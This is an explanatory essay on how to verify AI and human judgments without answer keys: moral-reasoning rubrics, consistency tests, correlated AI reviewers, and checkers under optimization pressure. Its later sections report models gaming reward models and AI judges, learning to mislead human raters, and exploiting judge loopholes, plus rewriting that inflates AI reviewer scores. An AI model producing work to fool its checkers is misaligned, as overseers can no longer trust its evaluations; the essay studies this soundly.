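Some researchers grade how people or models reason, which avoids the question of who is right. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. Criteria for the HIV case might include whether an answer considers the wife's risk, the effect on other patients' trust, and the option of giving the man time to tell her himself.

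Graders can apply such criteria fairly consistently. When two experts independently judged whether AI models' answers met each criterion, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75. An AI model then did the grading.

They also tested whether the rubrics favored one side. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The researchers wanted similar scores because they think many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. But this means a high score isn't evidence that the conclusion is right. If warning the wife was wrong, a well-argued defense of the warning would still score well.

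In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason according to a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism. Naming the theory narrows the question for a grader, much as sentencing guidelines do for a judge. The grader can check whether a utilitarian answer counts everyone's welfare equally without deciding whether welfare is all that matters.

The scores also depend heavily on how the experts worded the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 11,450 of these criteria against the benchmark's own instructions to list points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 44% as too specific and generated new wording, which another AI model reviewed. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

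Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores understated the models' moral reasoning ability. That may be right, but scores could also have risen because the rewritten rubrics made the test easier. Under those rubrics, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test hardly distinguished them. Deciding whether the rewrite removed unfair demands or useful ones also takes moral judgment.

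Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the human rubrics, weighted by importance. Those by four small models covered 81–86%, although the same models had scored only 53–58% when they analyzed the dilemmas in prose.

Listing what matters may therefore be the easier part of moral reasoning. Rubrics also check this part best, because a grader can see whether an answer mentions the wife's risk. Deciding whether that risk outweighs the promise to the patient is harder, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics can't fully test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning behind it.

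### What is there to verify?

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers. Prabhpal Singh defines moral realism as the view that moral claims can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If realists are right, the whole ethics committee could approve of the doctor's decision after years of reflection and still be mistaken. Their approval is then at best indirect evidence that the decision was right, and we lack an answer key because the moral truth is hard to know.

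Anti-realists reject at least one part of that definition. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay, 2007) surveys several of their positions. Expressivists think moral judgments mainly express attitudes rather than describe facts. They can still ask whether the committee's attitudes rest on false beliefs or conflict with one another. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. On their view, the committee can check the medical evidence and the logic, but there is no moral truth to find.

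Some philosophers instead think that moral truth depends on what people would accept if they were informed and had reflected carefully. On that view, approval can be part of what makes a judgment correct, but only if people give it under those conditions. A quick rating of an advice column wouldn't qualify, especially if the rating changed with the name at the top. Researchers could get closer to those conditions by giving people the relevant facts, time and opposing arguments, then testing whether their verdicts stayed the same when the wording and order changed. A realist could use the same procedure to remove some errors, but would still need a reason to think that the remaining judgments were true.

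## What consistency tests can and cannot catch

If an examiner passes an essay on Monday and fails the same essay on Friday, one of the two decisions is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A consistency test checks for answers that can't all be right, so the tester doesn't need an answer key.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such tests on AI models whose answers people can't check one by one. Each test relies on a rule that links the right answers to several questions, whatever those answers are. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

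| Test | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same input twice | Grade an essay again a week later | The grade changes |
| Reworded input | Describe a fact in a legal case in other words | The verdict changes |
| Swapped order | Show a judge two briefs in the opposite order | The judge prefers a different brief |
| A claim and its negation | Ask how likely rents are to rise, and how likely they are not to | The two probabilities don't add up to 100% |
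| Like cases treated alike | Make a suspect's criminal record worse and change nothing else | The suspect gets bail only with the worse record |

Most of these tests require little expertise, but deciding whether two cases are alike can take as much judgment as the verdict itself. An ethicist who approves of switching the boxcar but not of pushing the hiker is inconsistent only if there is no morally important difference between the two cases, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. If her verdict on the same case depends on which case she read first, as many philosophers' verdicts did, she is inconsistent whichever moral theory is correct.

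### A bet that loses either way

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that rents will rise next year and a 60% chance that they won't. Someone offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if rents rise and one that pays $1 if they don't. By her own probabilities each ticket is worth $0.60, so she pays $1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses $0.20 whatever happens.

Her probabilities add up to 120% when they should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is off by ten percentage points or more. The person selling the tickets can work this out without knowing anything about housing.

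A forecaster who says 90% and 10% would pay $1.00 for the two tickets and get $1.00 back, and so would one who says 10% and 90%. Both pass the test, even though at least one of them is badly wrong about rents.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. They imagine a trader betting against the forecaster in a market where prices move as the trader buys. If the forecaster gives probability p to a claim and n to its negation, the trader's guaranteed profit is

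profit = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − n)) + √((1 − p) × n))

The profit is about 0.04 for forecasts of 60% and 60%, and zero for 90% and 10%. It is also larger when an error of the same size occurs near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of about 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90% and give about 0.06.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

If the rule behind a consistency test is sound, a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because people can repeat their mistakes.

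Suppose a grader is right about 80% of essays and grades each one twice. If her mistakes are random, her two verdicts will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 94% of the matching verdicts will be right. But if all her mistakes come from a fixed belief, such as that long essays are good, she will repeat them, so her verdicts will always match and still only 80% will be right. A consistency test can't distinguish her from a grader who makes no mistakes.

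### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Chess programs play far better than people, so nobody can reliably check how they assess a difficult position. But anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and had the program Leela Chess Zero assess rotated and mirrored versions of each. Leela's score, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the positions.

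In a position from a master-level game, the chess program Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance. A beginner can see that one of these assessments is badly wrong, although Leela would easily beat the world champion. The example shows that finding a mistake can take less skill than producing the work. But a beginner who called every position even would do better than Leela on consistency tests, because he would never contradict himself, even though many of his assessments would be wrong.

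Passing a consistency test is also stronger evidence when someone has searched hard for failures. Fluri and colleagues used a search program to look for positions that Leela would assess inconsistently, and it found up to nine times as many of the most serious contradictions as random sampling did.

The same paper also tested language models on forecasting and law. GPT-4's probabilities for a claim and its negation often didn't add up to 100%, and they were off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs. Telling it to also consider the opposite question reduced this to 2.9%. But rewording then moved its forecast by more than 20 points on 17.3% of questions, up from 12.5%, so doing better on one test didn't make the model more consistent in general.

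In one test, a small model trained on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights decided whether a country had violated someone's rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact without changing its meaning rarely changed the verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most changed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. We can see that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing who deserves bail. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But a model could pass this test and still be a bad judge, for example by refusing bail to everyone.

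### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasting is a good area for checking how well consistency indicates accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency test on a range of AI forecasters, using one set of questions from forecasting websites and another written from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

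Overall, more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and how the researchers measured inconsistency. But the individual tests differed a lot, and the best predictor of accuracy was the test of conditional probabilities. For example, if a party has a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, the chance that it does both must be 20%. With the trader's profit as the measure of inconsistency, consistency on this test correlated with accuracy at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the test that compared a claim with its negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters who did better on the test tended to be less accurate.

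Part of the overall correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The researchers also tested only a limited range of forecasters, so the figures for single tests are rough.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would also make it more accurate. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency tests used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other tests or in accuracy.

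The forecaster who answered 60% to both questions shows how this can happen. The natural correction is to lower both figures to 50%, but if rents have a 90% chance of rising, that makes her forecast of a rise less accurate. A forecaster who knew nothing about the world would pass several of the tests, including the one for negations, by answering 50% to every question. Consistency may therefore be a useful sign of accuracy, but a much poorer one when someone has adjusted the forecaster to be consistent.

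### AI reviewers that repeat themselves

Peer review has no such answers to wait for, but researchers can ask an AI model to review the same paper again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that did this with 200 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR. Zongrui Yang and colleagues collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews, with ten runs for each paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

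Voss calls this a failure at the most basic task of a reviewer, which seems too harsh. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If each run had about a 94% chance of giving a paper its usual score, all ten scores would match on 56.5% of papers. The scores also stayed within one point of each other on 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. A one-point difference can still decide whether a borderline paper gets in, but the human committees at NeurIPS disagreed about far more than borderline papers.

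The more serious problem is that reviewers whose own verdicts are consistent can contradict each other. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each reviewed about two dozen papers a second time, each model switched between accept and reject on only one paper. But on 183 randomly chosen papers, Opus 4.6 favored accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. If each paper either deserved acceptance or didn't, the two models' error rates must have averaged at least 26%. A consistency test of either model alone would have shown very little wrong with it.

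The two versions agreed much more about which papers were stronger. On another 57 papers, their rankings of each paper against other submissions correlated at 0.73. So they disagreed mainly about how good a paper has to be.

A reviewer can also be consistent because it hardly distinguishes between papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of Guo's 24 main papers a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the 20 prize-winning papers each model reviewed, Sol gave 16 a 1 or a 2, and Astra gave 18 a 1 or a 2.

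Averaging repeated reviews doesn't correct this kind of error. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, averaged up to five ratings of each paper by GPT-4o-mini, an older model. At a fixed pass mark, kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many ratings they averaged, because averaging left the scores in the wrong place relative to the pass mark.

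### Checkers that share their mistakes

Comparing different models is a stronger test than rerunning one, but different models also share many mistakes. Almost all the models that graded the Thai bar exam, for example, leaned toward the same reading of an unclear rule.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) compared eight AI reviewers from different model families with the human reviewers of 1,404 conference papers. Each model agreed with the human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But all eight together scored papers only as well as two or three people, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

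A formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra reviewers. If k reviewers are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation c, their average score is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

reviewers with independent errors. With c = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and 100 reviewers are worth only 3.3.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more consistent but no closer to people's. Nine AI systems then acted as the official who makes the final decision. They unanimously went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had the AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they had the human reviews. Conferences make mistakes too, so the models may have been right about some of these papers, but their unanimity is little evidence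 that they were.

Mueller and colleagues also tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions not to conform. None made the models' judgments independent again while improving their scores.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in legal reasoning, though the evidence is weaker. GPT-5.4 analyzed 22 recent free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI judges then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was compared with the court's own. Agreement among the AI judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41, but their ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

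The students' ratings were a poor standard, however, because their alpha was only 0.09. They usually scored within a point of each other, but almost all their scores were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to agree about. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such students has a reliability of about 0.23. Even if the students and the AI judges were responding to the same quality, random error in both sets of ratings would limit the correlation to about 0.31 (√(0.41 × 0.23)). The low correlations therefore don't prove that the AI judges shared a mistaken idea of good reasoning, and the judges' agreement with one another doesn't rule it out. Finding out would take a larger study with more reliable human ratings.

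GPT-5.4 also predicted how the court would rule, and these predictions could be checked against the actual rulings. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well, and it would also have passed every repetition and rewording test.

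## When the producer learns what the checker rewards

Most of the checkers discussed so far judged work that nobody had tailored to them. But developers train AI models on checkers' scores, authors revise papers to satisfy reviewers, and students learn what graders like. A checker is under optimization pressure when producers are selected or trained for whatever it approves. A checker that does well on ordinary work can fail under this pressure, because the work it receives has been tailored to win its approval. How badly it fails depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

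### A checker that is only imprecise

Suppose a model writes N drafts and a checker picks the one with the highest score. True quality and the checker's scores both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is r. Measured in standard deviations from the average, a draft's true quality is then r times its score, plus noise that has nothing to do with the score. Picking the highest score leaves the average noise at zero, so

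expected quality of the pick = r × expected highest score among N drafts

A perfect checker has an r of 1, and an imprecise checker gets r times the perfect checker's gain. With 100 drafts, a perfect checker gains 2.51 standard deviations, and one with r = 0.5 gains 1.25. Reddy M and Karmakar prove this result in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) and confirm it by simulation.

Selecting from ten drafts with a perfect checker yields a gain of 1.54 standard deviations, while a checker with r = 0.5 needs more than 500 drafts to match that. But in this model, extra drafts never make the expected result worse.

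### A checker with a blind spot

Now suppose the checker judges 99% of drafts perfectly, but the other 1% contain a flaw that earns the top score. If any of the N drafts has such a flaw, the checker will pick one that does. With 100 drafts, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The table compares the two models, assuming that flawed drafts are two standard deviations worse than the average of the others. Gains are in standard deviations.

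| Drafts | Gain, perfect checker | Gain, r = 0.5 | Chance that the pick is flawed | Gain, checker with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

The checker with the blind spot is much better than the imprecise one when choosing among ten drafts, but worse than picking at random when choosing among 100. An ordinary accuracy test might miss the blind spot, because a random sample of 100 drafts has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones. Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for flawed drafts will write more of them.

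Real checkers probably have both problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a scoring model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured how this happens. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a scoring model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate its choices, then selected or trained answers for the smaller models' approval. The true score first rose and then fell, as it does with the blind spot. For selection, it followed the formula

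true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the checker. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. d grows slowly with the number of drafts, from about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 to 3.2 for the best of 60,000, the largest number tested.

Larger scoring models held up better, and so did those trained on more comparisons, though the benefit of more comparisons grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the improvement a checker can support grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the possible improvement by only about 40%.

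Both studies used a model in place of human judgment. As Gao and colleagues point out, this leaves out any difference between what people approve and what they really want.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are misled too. They trained models to answer questions about long texts, using two scoring models based on human judgments, and to write programs that passed two simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

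| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized scoring model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general scoring model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers and programs were hardly more correct after training, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones.

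This became a well-known result, but the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the scoring models for the question task were never given the text the questions were about. The model in training was given so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered. They fixed these problems in one of the two question settings and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests on people, and they still think the general risk is plausible.

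The original figures are therefore poor evidence about normal training. They may be a better guide to cases where the checker can't see what makes an answer right, because a producer can still gain approval by sounding right even if being right doesn't earn it. Such cases are common outside formal domains. A peer reviewer who has only the manuscript, for example, can't see how the authors ran their experiment.

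### Judges that looked equally good

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a score with judges that score immediately. The researchers used the judgments of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for true quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained other models to score well with those judges.

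On ordinary answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the stronger model almost equally well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for the largest judge that scored immediately and 0.89 for the largest that reasoned first. Using them in training led to very different results. Models trained with judges that scored immediately earned nearly the maximum score from them, while the stronger model's scores for the same answers eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed this failure. Adding rubrics raised the largest judge's alpha to 0.90 but didn't prevent it.

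With reasoning judges, the stronger model's scores kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to write text that misled AI judges instead of doing the tasks. It also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge.

The stronger model was supposed to be the standard of quality, but it made the same mistake as the judges it had trained. The researchers noticed only because the failure was obvious to a human reader, which a subtle flaw in a legal argument might not be.

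### Which flaw a model exploits first

An AI judge may have many blind spots, and a model in training won't exploit them all at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with various AI judges, some of which accepted certain kinds of worthless answer. They predicted which kind the model would exploit first from its

exposure = how often the model writes it × how often the judge accepts it

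Suppose a model produces one kind of worthless answer 0.1% of the time, and the judge always accepts it. It produces another kind 1% of the time, and the judge accepts that one half the time. The second kind is rewarded five times as often, so the model should learn it first. In all 12 of the main training runs in which a model exploited a flaw, the flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the model produces such an answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first flaw in only six of those runs.

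A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether models would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

In the experiment, models exploited flaws only on hard problems. A model rarely earns a reward honestly on these problems, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts earns more than most of its other answers. This is a problem for oversight because people most need help with checking on hard tasks. But the researchers had deliberately taught the model to produce the worthless answers, which it otherwise almost never wrote, so the experiment is good evidence about which flaw a model exploits first but much weaker evidence about how often models find one unaided.

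### Essays and papers written for software

Grading software had the same problem long before AI judges. In 2014, Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, presented BABEL, a program that writes grammatical nonsense. Engadget (2014) quotes one of its sentences: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, a BABEL essay scored 5.4 out of 6 on a writing program that used the same scoring technology as a business school admission test.

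The article also mentions a 2012 study that found little difference between machine and human grades on large batches of essays. The two findings are compatible. According to a commentary from NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, one grading program favored long essays and rare words. Students who write well probably tend to write more and know more words, but BABEL could produce long, meaningless essays with rare words.

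ETS, which runs the GRE admission test for graduate schools, uses its e-rater software for one of the two scores on each GRE essay. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that e-rater also gave BABEL essays high scores. ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded by studying how to detect BABEL essays without flagging genuine ones. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman objected that this "solves a problem that does not exist", because BABEL was a research tool and no student could use it in an exam. A BABEL detector does not address the problem of students who learn to pad their essays with long words.

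AI reviewers of research papers have a similar weakness, which Science News covered in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that automated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), changing only the papers' presentation, not their methods or results, raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. The paper calls AI reviewers "easier to impress than to convince". *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a more modest effect, with revisions to suit an AI reviewer raising the overall score of 36% of 984 papers.

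Some of these gains may be deserved, since clearer writing improves a paper. But Baumann and colleagues found that when the rewriting changed more than style, it mostly added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

### Stopping early and changing the criteria

The simplest remedy is to optimize less against the checker's score. In the blind-spot model, true quality peaks at about 13 drafts, so someone who stopped there would get most of the benefit and little of the harm. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the checker's score keeps rising past the peak and only a measure of true quality would show it.

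Developers can also change the criteria before a model has fully adapted to them, which helped Motwani and colleagues' story-writing model keep improving. But someone has to choose the new criteria, and honest producers lose a stable standard, just as a student can't prepare well for an exam if the marking scheme changes every week. There is little evidence yet on whether this works for long expert work such as legal briefs.

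Banning known flaws one at a time looks less promising. In each of four training runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of worthless answer, and the model exploited another kind.

A broader option is to retrain the checker regularly on people's judgments of the model's latest work. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new checker for each, adds β × d × ln(k) to the true score. Going from ten rounds to 100 therefore adds only as much as going from one to ten, but the cost of human judgments keeps growing. New judgments don't help if people have the same blind spot as the checker.

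### Using several checkers

Suppose three checkers are each fooled by 1% of drafts, and a draft's score is the lowest of the three they give it. If their errors are independent, only one draft in a million would fool all three. If the same drafts fool all of them, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts is still flawed 63% of the time.

AI reviewers seem to share many weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores, and that rewriting the text raised scores from all three models they tested. The misleading answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment also worked on judges that were not used in training.

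Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' mistakes are more varied, so a trick that works on one may not work on the next. This is plausible, but human reviewers are also inconsistent. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, different people's scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26. Human panels may be hard to exploit partly because their verdicts are hard to predict, and that unpredictability is also a problem for people who submit good papers.

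Extra checkers cost money and reject more good work. If three checkers each pass 90% of good drafts and make independent mistakes, only 73% of good drafts will pass all three. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining scoring models reduced over-optimization. But with enough training, a model might still find any blind spots the combined models share.

### Hidden audits

In a hidden audit, someone examines a random sample of the work much more carefully than the usual checker does, and the producer doesn't learn the results. Audits are very good at detecting a flaw that has become common. If 63% of the pieces are flawed, a sample of five will include at least one flawed piece 99% of the time. If only 1% are flawed, the sample must contain about 300 pieces to have a 95% chance of including one.

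Making that many careful checks can be expensive, as marking the olympiad solutions was for Pandit and colleagues. The auditor also has to recognize the flaw. Reading the answers was enough in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but an auditor who favors confident prose will approve the same bad essays as a checker that rewards it. And if developers keep retraining a model until it passes the audit, they are training it to satisfy the auditor as well as the checker.

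Reddy M and Karmakar provide some evidence that auditing can work when the results are also used to correct the checker. They trained a model to write programs, using a scoring model as the checker, and ran the programs to see whether they worked. With a fixed checker, true performance fell by 90%. When they updated the checker with real results for 10% of the work, true performance was six times as high as with the fixed one. Updating it with an AI judge's opinions was less effective. This supports the view that checking is more reliable where experiments limit how far a producer can fool the checker. For essays or policy advice, the audit would usually be another opinion, and evidence that this works is missing.

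### Waiting for real outcomes

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that a producer can predict reality but can't game it. That is true when the test is whether a bridge stands, but people often judge outcomes by a measurement, which producers can game. A minister judged by next year's rents might cap them even if the cap means fewer homes in ten years.

Waiting is also risky, because other people can rely on a mistaken result until someone exposes it. To get faster feedback, Reddy M and Karmakar propose training a model to predict outcomes and correcting it as real outcomes arrive. Until those outcomes arrive, the model may have blind spots like any other checker.

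For some judgments, such as whether the doctor should have warned his patient's wife, no later outcome would settle the matter.
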